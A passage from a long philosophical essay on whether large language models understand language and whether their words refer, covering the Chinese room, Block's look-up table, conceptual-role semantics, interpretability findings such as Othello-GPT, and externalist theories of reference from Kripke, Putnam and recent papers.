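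Block's counterexample is a much stupider machine. Suppose a team writes down every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When a judge types something, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next one. When the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three remarks, and so on for an hour. Its replies are always sensible, but it only looks them up. Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

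Nobody could build this table. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn and made 30 of them, the table would need 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, therefore calls it at best a logical possibility, and adds that transformers aren't look-up tables. But Block needs only a logical possibility to refute a definition. A more direct objection, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, is that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, counts against it. For instance, a table written in advance would have trouble with questions about this morning's news, although it could contain the reply that it hasn't seen the news.

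Both machines have the reliable ability, so anyone who thinks that neither understands must reject the first account. Neither can pick out a hamburger, so both lack referential competence. Schank's program applies one description of restaurants to many stories, which gives it a little inferential competence and a crude model of the situation, whatever the man in the room experiences. The table has neither, because its entries are independent, so changing the row about the burned hamburger would not change any other row.

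The Chinese room is so persuasive because readers imagine themselves as the man, who has no conscious grasp of Chinese. Searle thinks understanding and consciousness are linked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, people who reject that link can hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness. Lyre cites priming experiments, which suggest that people process the meanings of some words unconsciously, and so that not every step of understanding is conscious. But the participants were conscious beings, so the experiments don't show that something with no experience could understand.

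If Searle is right, nothing researchers find inside a language model could show that it understands, since a clerk could carry out the same computation without understanding it. But researchers have to look inside if Block is right, because good answers don't settle whether the model understands.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, a view that philosophers call conceptual role theory.

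Piantadosi and Hill's main example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of clear glass, too small to see, or bigger than a house for posting very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use a pheromone as a stamp. Nobody who knows the term "postage stamp" has considered all these cases, so they conclude that its referents can't determine the concept. The cases share a role, since in each one someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. If a related concept changes, the concept of a stamp changes with it. When credit cards became a form of payment, for example, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

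In logic, for example, a symbol means "and" if combining it with TRUE and TRUE gives TRUE, and combining it with any other pair of truth values gives FALSE. A network whose internal states combined in this way would have the concept of "and", whatever the states were made of. Piantadosi and Hill infer that nobody can determine what a model means from its architecture, training data or training objective, since none of these shows how its internal states relate to one another.

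They think a model can learn these relations from text because human concepts shaped the text, much as people could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity shaped those movements. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data contained no zinc ions, yet it often arranges a protein's side chains correctly around the place where one belongs.

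The stamp example shows that nobody keeps a complete list of a word's referents in mind, but using the word could still depend on contact with some of them. Piantadosi and Hill count reference as one optional part of a concept's role, so on their view Bender and Koller's octopus knows some of what "coconut" means, but not what coconuts look like. They also treat understanding as a matter of degree. People had a meaningful concept of water before they knew it was H₂O, and the discovery enriched it. The theory therefore fits inferential competence well, but it gives no threshold at which a system starts to understand. Much of the evidence they could offer in 2022 was success at tasks, which the table machine shows is not enough by their own standard.

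### Søgaard's map of the debate

Søgaard sorts the published views by two things: whether they allow language models inferential or referential competence, and what they think would supply reference.

| Position | Inferential competence | Referential competence | Source of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All syntax | No | No | None |
| Inference only | Yes | No | None |
| Internal map | Yes | Yes | A structure inside the model that matches the structure of the world |
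| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes | Causal links to earlier users of the words |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | Exchanges with people |

He places Searle, Bender and Koller, and Landgrebe and Smith in the first row, and Piantadosi and Hill in the second. He thinks the first row is barely tenable. Someone who denies that models have any inferential competence has to say that the models memorised all their correct inferences, but models handle text they have never seen and are too small to store more than a fraction of their training data. He suspects that people in the first row would accept the second if pressed, and are using "syntax" for what others call inferential semantics.

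Søgaard also identifies a gap in the reasoning behind the first row. A model with a syntactic objective isn't necessarily "syntax all the way down". That conclusion also requires the premise that syntax is never enough for semantics. Søgaard takes this premise from Paul and Patricia Churchland and regards it as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Searle would disagree, since he offers the Chinese room as a demonstration that needs no experiment.

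Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a pretrained model so good at dialogue that post-training leaves every weight unchanged. On that view, the model understands after post-training but not before, and copies of the two versions differ in the same way, even though they are all identical. He finds this absurd. Someone who thinks reference depends on history might not, because a perfect forgery of a banknote also differs from a real one only in its history. Søgaard defends a sixth position, on which internal structure and communicative chains both contribute. He suggests that internal structure matters more for colour words and communicative chains more for proper names.

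### "It only predicts the next token"

Popular scepticism usually relies on a shorter argument: developers trained the model only to predict the next token, so that is all it does, and predicting tokens isn't understanding. This argument depends on an unstated premise, that a training objective determines the mechanism a model uses to meet it. If that premise is false, a model could predict tokens through many different internal processes, some of which might amount to understanding.

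Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call this style of argument "Justaism" because it dismisses a system as "just a" something. They parody it by arguing that people are "just next-child producers", since evolution favoured whatever left the most descendants. That simple criterion produced human minds, which defeats the general premise that simple objectives must produce simple systems. But the analogy gives no reason to think that next-token prediction in particular leads to understanding. Hussain and colleagues also admit that it is loose, as our ancestors' environment may have been richer than web text and competition for resources may also have mattered. They add that, because of post-training, it is often false that a model is trained only to predict the next token.

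Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, object to the argument's logic, as Millière and Buckner do with their Redescription Fallacy, because a model can be a text predictor without being just a text predictor. A sceptic could repair the argument by adding that text prediction completely explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that this begs the question, since the sceptic must either count understanding among the things the model does, which concedes the point, or exclude it, which assumes the conclusion. This reply is too quick, because a sceptic could set out to explain the model's outputs, described neutrally as strings of text, and leave open whether producing them takes understanding. Their other objection, that no one has such an explanation for language models or for brains, is harder to answer.

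In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) conclude that the repaired argument would need the training explanation to compete with the explanation that mentions understanding, so that accepting one meant rejecting the other. The training explanation would also have to be the better of the two.

They doubt that next-token prediction and reasoning are competing explanations of what a model does. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and predicting the end of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic task. Next-token prediction on a broad collection of text includes countless tasks like these, so saying that a model predicts the next token doesn't rule out that it reasons.

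The simpler explanation of a model's output is that it was trained to predict the next token, but this tells us almost nothing. In the Sally-Anne test, someone moves an object while Sally is away, and the model must say where she will look for it. A model that passes because it represents what the characters believe should also pass unfamiliar versions of the story, while one that has learned a superficial pattern should fail some of them. The explanation from training fits both results, and would fit any other output too.

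Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the argument sometimes works, and they give an example that bears on the conscious-grasp account. Human writing is full of descriptions of experience, so a model trained on it would produce such descriptions whether or not it experiences anything. A chatbot's statement that it consciously grasps a sentence is therefore very weak evidence that it does.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make four replies to this argument. First, it would count against people too, since human learning also relies heavily on statistical patterns. Second, representing the world may be a means to prediction, since a model with some grasp of physics will predict a physics textbook better. Third, models have abilities they weren't directly trained for, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Fourth, researchers have found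 structured representations inside models. The third reply is the weakest, because we would expect a good text predictor to continue a pattern set by a few examples. The fourth is the strongest, because it offers evidence of what the training objective produced rather than speculation about what it might produce.

### What researchers found inside

The premise that an objective fixes its mechanism fails even in a very small case. In a 2023 study that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. At first the network memorised the training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data it also got the new ones right, and when the researchers examined its internal computations, they found that it was using a general method, placing the numbers on a circle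 and adding angles. On a clock face, for example, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The mechanism changed from something like Block's table to something like arithmetic while the objective stayed the same.

The best-known evidence about models of a situation comes from the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style network to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. The transcripts contained only lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules or board. The network's predictions were almost always legal moves. The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to guess from the network's internal activations whether each square was black, white or empty.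 The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

A probe could succeed even if the activations contained only the list of moves, because the probe itself might have learned to work out the board from that list. To check, the researchers edited the activations to change the colour of a square, and the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. This also worked for positions that no legal game could reach. In another test, they removed from the training data all games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, and the network did just as well on those games.

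Othello-GPT had no human feedback and was trained only to predict the next move, so it is a direct counterexample to the premise about mechanisms. It also satisfies the fourth account of understanding on a small scale, since the board is the situation that the transcript describes. But Othello is an unusually favourable case. The board completely determines which moves are legal, so a network can predict legal moves perfectly by tracking only 64 squares. Ordinary text describes situations much more loosely. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others, so a determined critic could call the board a matter of syntax.

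Later results have been mixed. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) devised stricter tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about which strings a simple machine has to tell apart. In Othello, for example, if two sequences of moves lead to the same board, a model should treat exactly the same continuations as legal after both. They applied such tests to games, navigation and logic puzzles, and found that some networks that did well on the usual measures had much less coherent internal models than others. A network can therefore give legal moves nearly all the time and still have an inconsistent model of the board.

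Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) used simple linear probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2, an ordinary language model. The results looked much like a map and a timeline. This is good evidence of organised general knowledge, which supports inferential competence. It is weaker evidence that the model follows the situation in a particular story, and probing alone doesn't show that the model uses the information recovered.

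Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) came closer to testing referential competence. They gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, small grids of zeros with a single 1, along with a few examples of how to name the position of the 1. After seeing only northerly and easterly examples, GPT-3 could name southerly and westerly positions. It also succeeded when the researchers rotated all the directions, so it is unlikely that it was repeating its training data. GPT-3 seems to have learned from text how directions relate to one another, so a few examples were enough to connect all of them to the grid. However, the grid was still text, and the researchers supplied the examples that connected direction words to it.

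In a milder version of the argument, models have some internal structure but can only recombine text they have already seen. If rearranging familiar symbols counts as recombination, then mathematicians also only recombine when they write a proof. The claim counts against models only if it means that they put together pieces that often occur together. The network trained on modular addition did more than that. It used a general method to correctly answer sums it had never seen, which is inferential competence in one very small domain.

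The milder argument may have been closer to the truth for early language models. Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that the parrot metaphor fit earlier models but stopped fitting when models began to write out intermediate steps, check them and build on them. They think this reasoning is still brittle because it lacks grounding and common sense.

### Where the training objective still shows

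Sceptics who drop the premise about mechanisms can still point out that a training objective influences which mechanisms training favours, and therefore where they fail, even though it doesn't determine what a network computes. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models are shaped by the problem they are trained to solve. If so, models should do worst when the right answer is improbable text.

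A well-known riddle shows the pattern. A father and son are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models still gave this answer when the riddle said that the dead parent was the mother, or that the surgeon was a man. The models gave the usual answer because the wording was familiar.

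Such errors don't prove that a model can't reason. People make similar ones. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", though they know that it was Noah. Other failures come from the way a model receives its input. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a tokeniser may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limitation of eyesight. An error that is compatible with understanding can still show something about how a system works. The mistake on the surgeon riddle is informative because it consists of giving the answer that usually follows.

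*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, September 2026) tests both the old argument and the surviving one. The researchers described invented languages to five models without examples of correct output, and designed the rules so that the right answers would look nothing like ordinary text. The models were GPT-4o, Llama, OLMo, and Qwen with and without its thinking mode, and each produced 50 outputs per rule.

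Every prompt in one task listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". The model had to write a story, either in a new language built from those pairs or in plain English. If models merely echoed the prompt, the pairs should have been about equally common in both kinds of story. In GPT-4o's stories, they made up a median of 56.6% of all letter pairs in the new language and 0.2% in English. For OLMo, the figures were 70.7% and 0.6%. In another task, models had to add an irrelevant second verb after each verb. When the instructions also required the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning, the two verbs became less alike in every model's output.

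The hardest tasks were to translate between two invented languages. In one task, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so copying the ending would change the meaning. All five models' answers came closer to the correct translation than random strings did. A harder version used mostly numerals and punctuation, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 for Qwen in thinking mode, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

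These results refute the claim that models follow only surface statistics, at least for the better models. They also bear on inferential competence, because the models had to work out what a description implied and act on it. Beating random strings in the easier translation task shows little, since a model could do it partly by reusing characters from the prompt. When the harder version prevented this, most of the success disappeared. Zimmerman and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that generation stays tied to familiar forms, which the surviving argument predicts. They also provide little evidence about prediction alone, because Llama was the only base model in the group, and in the story task it hardly used the rare pairs whether the prompt asked for them or not.

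The reliable-ability account needs a different kind of test, because one good answer doesn't establish reliability. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests set by other instructors. The tutor would begin to suspect that the student had cheated or memorised the questions. Critics have raised the same suspicion about language models and tests like Sally-Anne, citing Ullman's 2023 finding that small changes to a task can affect how well a model does.

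Inconsistent answers could come from random slips or from a lack of understanding. A model that slips at random 5% of the time would get ten tries in a row right only about 60% of the time, but these scattered errors are only weak evidence that it doesn't understand the questions. If the failures instead cluster on certain questions and appear whenever the wording changes, the model probably never understood those questions and was relying on a particular phrasing. An average score doesn't distinguish between these two cases, but asking each question several times in the same words, and then several times in new words, would help distinguish them.

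## Whether a model's words refer to things

People often refer to things they barely understand, so a model's words might refer even if the model failed every test of understanding. In 1977 the philosopher Saul Kripke distinguished what a speaker refers to from what the speaker's words refer to. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025) gives the example of a neighbour who admires a dog in a nearby yard and says "That deerhound is beautiful" of what is actually a wolfhound. She is referring to the wolfhound, because that is the dog she has in mind and wants to draw attention to, but the word "deerhound" still refers to a different breed, because its reference depends on the conventions of English, which her mistake doesn't change.

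The main defences of reference in language models are about words. They leave open whether a model itself ever refers to anything.

### Ants, names and chains

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant crawling across sand and leaving a trail that happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw anyone. Putnam concluded that the trail doesn't depict Churchill and that resemblance alone never makes one thing represent another.

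Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt the example to language. Ants at a picnic form a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything. The question is whether a language model that outputs this sentence is more like the ants or Luke.

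Luke's knowledge of Peano doesn't explain the difference. Suppose he has only ever read one very short article about Peano, consisting of that one false sentence. The only thing of substance he believes about "Peano" is then true of Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's message would be about Gödel, and it would be true. The message is false, so something other than his beliefs must connect his word to Peano.

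Kripke's explanation is a chain of communication. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name spreads from one person to the next. Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without remembering who first mentioned him or knowing anything that distinguishes him from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann. Kripke adds the condition that people who receive a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition, so their use of the name doesn't refer to the emperor.

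Putnam made a similar case for general words. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they say something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech, because they defer to people who know about trees on what the words refer to. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but on Earth the word referred to H₂O and on Twin Earth to XYZ. Semantic externalism is the view that reference depends partly on facts like these, outside the speaker's head.

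### The history of the training text

The argument that language models receive only form is also used to argue that their words don't refer. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that form doesn't determine what a word refers to, but they deny that models receive only form. People wrote the training text, and their uses of "Peano" trace back to Peano. A model may be unable to detect this history, but Luke can't detect it either. He would wrongly guess that the name leads back to whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but it still refers to Peano when he uses it.

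If this is right, a model's lack of contact with the world doesn't by itself stop its words from referring. Mandelkern and Linzen note that this doesn't show that the words do refer. They leave open whether a model's use of "Peano" continues the chain in the right way, which they think depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers. The model's fluent conversation is some evidence that it belongs.

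One possible requirement for membership is drawing roughly the same inferences as other speakers. Someone who can't recognise an elm still knows that an elm is a tree. Mandelkern and Linzen see no special difficulty here, since language models are best at learning relations between words.

A requirement of intention is harder to assess. Luke's case shows that a speaker needn't intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, and small children refer to things without thinking about reference or speech communities. The remaining candidate is an implicit intention to use a word as one's community uses it. Luke has this intention and the ants don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to know whether a language model could have it. Someone might argue that intending anything requires consciousness or goals of one's own. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only that critics not hold models to a higher standard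 than children.

They end with the example of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and one day writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would presumably say that he had referred to Peano. The example persuasively suggests that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but it doesn't help with the question of intention, because Izzy has a human brain and we naturally assume that he means something by what he writes.

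### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think Mandelkern and Linzen leave out the part of Kripke's account that matters. Someone who names an aardvark "Napoleon" may have learned the name from people who used it for the emperor, so picking up a name from a community can't be enough to refer to what the community refers to. The speaker must also intend to defer to that community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that this intention can be implicit. In their version of the Peano story, a student called Lucy finds the name on an unreliable web page and forms a concept of Peano, which explains her later uses of the name. If she gave the name to an aardvark, she would form a second concept, which would explain her use of the name for the aardvark. They deny that language models have anything that could play the role of these concepts, because of how the models work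 and how developers train them.

Kripke's aardvark example shows that an intention can break a chain of reference, but not that the chain breaks whenever there is no intention. Koch relies on this distinction in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025). He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. He thinks Kripke's condition is meant to exclude people who knowingly depart from a name's established use.

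Koch distinguishes picking up a name from using it later. People use familiar names more or less automatically, so he thinks a later use refers as long as the speaker doesn't intend to change the reference. When a speaker first picks up a name, something has to ensure that her future uses will match other people's past ones. An intention does this in people, but Koch argues that design does it in language models, because developers build them to use words as the training texts use them. A model without intentions can't decide to call an aardvark "Napoleon". If a user tells it that her aardvark has that name, it will use the name for the aardvark, but the user is the one who intends to change the reference.

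The weak point is that reference can also change by accident. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Europeans who meant to follow local usage misunderstood it and applied the name to the island. Language models can make a similar mistake. Suppose the training text mentions two chemists with the same name, and the model writes a single biography that mixes facts about both. Nobody intended to change what the name referred to, and the model's design didn't prevent the mix-up.

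Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that a speaker associates with it. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever adapted this to AI, proposing that a system can refer to the dominant source of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so either the name has no dominant source or its dominant source is Muhammad Ali. In the second case, a system that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to Ali.

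This objection works only if the name has one dominant source across the whole training set. When a bank's chatbot answers a customer, the customer's records are the main source of what it writes about him. Mandelkern and Linzen similarly expect the surrounding words to show whether "kiwi" in a model's output refers to the fruit or the bird. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's more basic point is that almost everything has a cause, and most effects don't represent their causes. A causal theory therefore has to explain why a model's vectors carry information about Peano when the wear on his old desk refers to nobody.

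### Green's alternative to the chain

Green agrees with Koch that models' words refer but thinks his argument is needlessly controversial. Koch had written that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts do. Green objects that people probably don't learn words by placing them in a vector space, and that a model can't see a beach ball and describe it as red, as the writer of a training text might have done. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he was describing what developers build the models to do, regardless of how the models do it. He adds that, on the chain theory, nobody needs to be able to recognise what a name refers to in order to use it to refer. Both of Koch's replies seem right.

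Green also points out that Koch considered only explicit intentions. Suppose a woman mentions "Barack Obama" several times and, when asked, says she did not intend to refer to anyone. We would start to doubt that she had been talking about the former president, although she never intended to use the name differently. So perhaps people do need an intention each time they use a name, if only an implicit one. It is less clear what this implies for a system that, by Koch's assumption, never has intentions. We may doubt the woman because we expect people to have intentions.

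Green's own argument uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, in which someone produces words as parts of a grammatical sentence, whether or not she knows what they mean. If Green said "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a Swahili noun and the second a verb, he would still have produced a Swahili sentence meaning that the dog barks. If dust settled on a countertop in the shape of those letters, it would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing the pattern. Language models are very sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings. This argument has the advantage of covering words such as "all" and "not", which don't name anything and so don't have a chain leading back to a thing.

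Koch replies that phatic acts require intentions too. Austin wrote that a speaker must utter words *as* belonging to a language, and Koch takes this to mean that the speaker must intend them to belong to it. If someone's cough happens to sound like "go", she hasn't said "go". But Green's account already excludes the cough, because grammar had nothing to do with it.

Koch's other example is a stronger objection to Green's account. Suppose Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and uses it in a grammatical English sentence, and someone he has never heard of happens to have that name. He clearly hasn't referred to that person. Grammar can identify a word as a name, but it can't determine whose name it is. The same problem arises when a chatbot invents a citation to "E. Marsh". There may well be real people with that name, but the citation doesn't refer to any of them. Green therefore needs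 something like Koch's chain for names, though Green's account may still explain how a model's other words have meaning.

### Water, oxygen and "here"

The chain theory also faces objections that have little to do with AI. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history can't determine its reference if we describe that history without mentioning anyone's intentions or beliefs. He relies on the theory that we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a difference between them. His example is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, though most of them don't. If John has paresis and two other people don't, we can explain why he got it and they didn't by saying that only he had untreated syphilis.

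The history of "water" on Earth explains in this way why the word refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since XYZ played no part in that history. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was also present, as part of the H₂O, every time someone pointed at water and used the word. Ostertag considers whether deferring to chemists would help, since in scientific work they might reserve the word for pure samples of H₂O. But chemists also ask for a glass of water, and even in the laboratory what they count as water depends on the experiment. An account that avoids mentioning beliefs can't easily explain how the rest of us defer only to the right uses.

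This is a good argument against the idea that causal history alone fixes reference. It does less damage to the claim Mandelkern and Linzen need, because the training text comes from people who already used "water" to refer. These people's interests and intentions may have settled long ago that the word refers to the liquid and not to one of its components. A small child who has never heard of oxygen can ask for water without settling this again. The remaining question is whether a model can inherit the word's reference as the child does, which is again the dispute about intention.

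In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy accept that the externalist argument applies to some words, but only to a narrow class. The argument was designed for names and for words such as "water". They think tracing the history of "democracy" or "love" would lead to concepts, not to an object. Other words depend on the speaker's situation. "Here" normally refers to the speaker's location, and a language model doesn't seem to be anywhere in particular. To know who "us" refers to, we often have to guess which group the speaker has in mind, and Baggio and Murphy think a model has none in mind.

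"Here" may be easier to explain than "us". When a satnav tells a driver to turn left here, "here" refers to the junction the car has reached. Nobody intended to refer to that junction at that moment, but the device's role in the situation is enough to determine the reference. A chatbot's "here" often works in a similar way, as in "Here is the recipe". But if a chatbot writes that grief comes to all of us, the natural reading is that it has included itself among people, and the history of the word "us" doesn't determine which group it should refer to instead.

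Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is that words don't refer at all. They are internalists, who think that a word's meaning is a set of instructions to the mind of a person who knows the language. People can use words to refer, as the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1950, but on this view neither Luke's "Peano" nor a model's refers to anyone by itself. Baggio and Murphy point out that a bug in the phone could have produced the same marks as Luke's message. They conclude that the difference between the ants and Luke lies in how the reader responds. But the phone example shows only that a reader can't always tell where a message came from, not that its origin makes no difference to what it means.

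Baggio and Murphy also see a problem with denying that machine text is about anything. If a model writes a biography of Peano, we want to say that some of its statements are true and others false. They therefore propose that the text is *about* whatever it would be about if a person had written it, even though the model can't refer. As it stands, this proposal is too broad, because the ants' trail would also be about Peano if a person had written it. To exclude the trail, they would have to add a condition on how the text came to exist, and the history of the training text is an obvious candidate.

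They imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell English sentences, and as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. They think it obvious that nothing of philosophical interest would follow. An externalist can agree that the ant-trail model's words refer to nobody, and add that externalism predicts this difference between the two models, because only the people who wrote Wikipedia were writing about anyone.

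### Reference from the designers' intentions

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) thinks that ChatGPT's names refer but that no chain of communication passes through its training. He argues that training uses posts only as data about which words follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it makes no difference whether the authors meant anything. In his view, the reference comes from the purposes of the system's designers.

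Wheeler gives the example of a bank that sends automatic messages to an e-mail account he shares with his son, who is also called Samuel. A message addressed to "SAMUEL" is for one of them, though nobody at the bank had either man in mind. This is because that man once filled in a form, and the bank set up its computers so that the name on a message would belong to the right customer. Similarly, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" can state a truth without intending to, because its makers designed it to. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT's sentences can also be true or false, because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers.

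The comparison with counting is weak, because a count of "and" leaves out everything else about the books, whereas a trained model retains a great deal about how people used "Peano". Wheeler also cites ChatGPT's account of its own workings as evidence against Koch, though he recognises that the model isn't looking inside itself when it answers such questions. Other answers in his appendix favour Koch anyway, including one in which ChatGPT wrote that its words inherit their "referential networks from human sources".

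A more serious difficulty is that the designers' general purpose doesn't single out Peano. At the bank, the form connects the name to one of the two Samuels. Wheeler suggests that detailed descriptions make this connection for ChatGPT, so that a name refers to whoever fits what the model has learned. But this brings back the problem that Luke illustrated. If everything a model had learned about "Peano" came from Luke's article, the description would fit Gödel. The designers' purpose may explain why ChatGPT's sentences, unlike the ants' trail, are true or false at all, but the history of the name also seems necessary to determine whom they are about. This explanation also fits chatbots better than base models.

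### Libraries and newly coined names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a related view they call bibliotechnism, on which a language model is a cultural technology like a printing press or a photocopier that passes on information but doesn't create any. A photocopy of a book means what the book means, though the copier has no intentions. An obvious problem is that language models constantly write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a new sentence can still have derivative meaning, because its content depends on the content of the original human text.

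According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the defence relies on the claim that models are causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible, and so tend to produce intelligible text. They object with a thought experiment in which the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and produced text with exactly the same statistics. The model would have learned the same weights and would write the same things, so they conclude that it responds to statistics and not to intelligibility.

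But a photocopier would fail this test too. It would produce the same copy of a book whichever language the author had been using, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. In the imagined case, the copy would mean what the words mean in English*. The test also changes what the text means without making it unintelligible, since speakers of English* could read it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a stronger argument when they say that copying has to preserve meaning, and that someone who copied a book carelessly enough would end up with nonsense. So a defender of derivative meaning still has to explain why recombining millions of texts is more like copying than garbling.

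New names are a harder problem for the library view, and Lederman and Mahowald raise it themselves. A library can't introduce a name for someone whom none of its books has named, but a chatbot seems able to. Suppose a historian gives a chatbot forty unsigned letters. It replies that one person wrote six of them, suggests calling this person Osric, and adds that Osric was probably left-handed. This last statement seems to be a claim about a real person, and it could be true or false. Other people have been called Osric, but no chain connects them to the letters, and nobody had used the name for the person who wrote these six.

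Kripke allowed that people can introduce a name by description as well as by pointing. Koch thinks that a model could do this in principle, and that users could then pick up the name. "Osric" would refer to whoever wrote the six letters, and the words in that description would get their reference from ordinary English. But introducing a name this way is normally something a person decides to do. If the model decides nothing, the historian might make the decision when she accepts the name. No person would make it if two programs exchanged messages about Osric and nobody ever read them. Someone who holds the library view has to say either that "Osric" refers to nobody in those messages or that a name can acquire a reference without anyone giving it one.

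Lederman and Mahowald point out that the problem would disappear if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretationist philosophers hold that a system has these attitudes whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well. On this theory, a model might intend to name someone even if it had no conscious experience. People who reject the theory will find this solution too easy.

### The vector grounding problem

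Whether a model's words refer to things is a separate question from whether anything inside the model is about the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière update an old puzzle about AI programs that manipulated symbols. If a program relates its symbols only to other symbols, what connects any of them to things? Language models compute with vectors instead, but the same puzzle arises. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite this problem to support their view that the models can't refer, but Mollo and Millière think some models can overcome it.

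They distinguish five things that people mean by grounding:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perception and action, as when the thought of a lemon brings back the taste.
- Relational grounding connects it to other representations, much as a dictionary connects words to other words.
- Communicative grounding is what people do in conversation to make sure they have understood each other.
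- Epistemic grounding connects statements to a store of facts, such as a database.

Mollo and Millière argue that the problem is about referential grounding, which a model could have without sensorimotor grounding. They draw on theories on which an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. The state gets this function from its history, for instance because evolution or learning preserved it for carrying that information. This offers an answer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point that most effects don't represent their causes. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but doesn't represent it on these theories, because it wasn't preserved for carrying that information.

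Pretraining rewards a model for matching text, so it is doubtful whether pretraining gives the model's states the function of tracking anything else. Human feedback can also reward the model for matching the world. If raters check the facts and prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, training strengthens whatever produced the true answer. Mollo and Millière therefore think that models trained with human feedback are good candidates for referential grounding. But if raters don't check the facts and prefer confident, well-written answers, training may only give the model's states the function of tracking what raters like.

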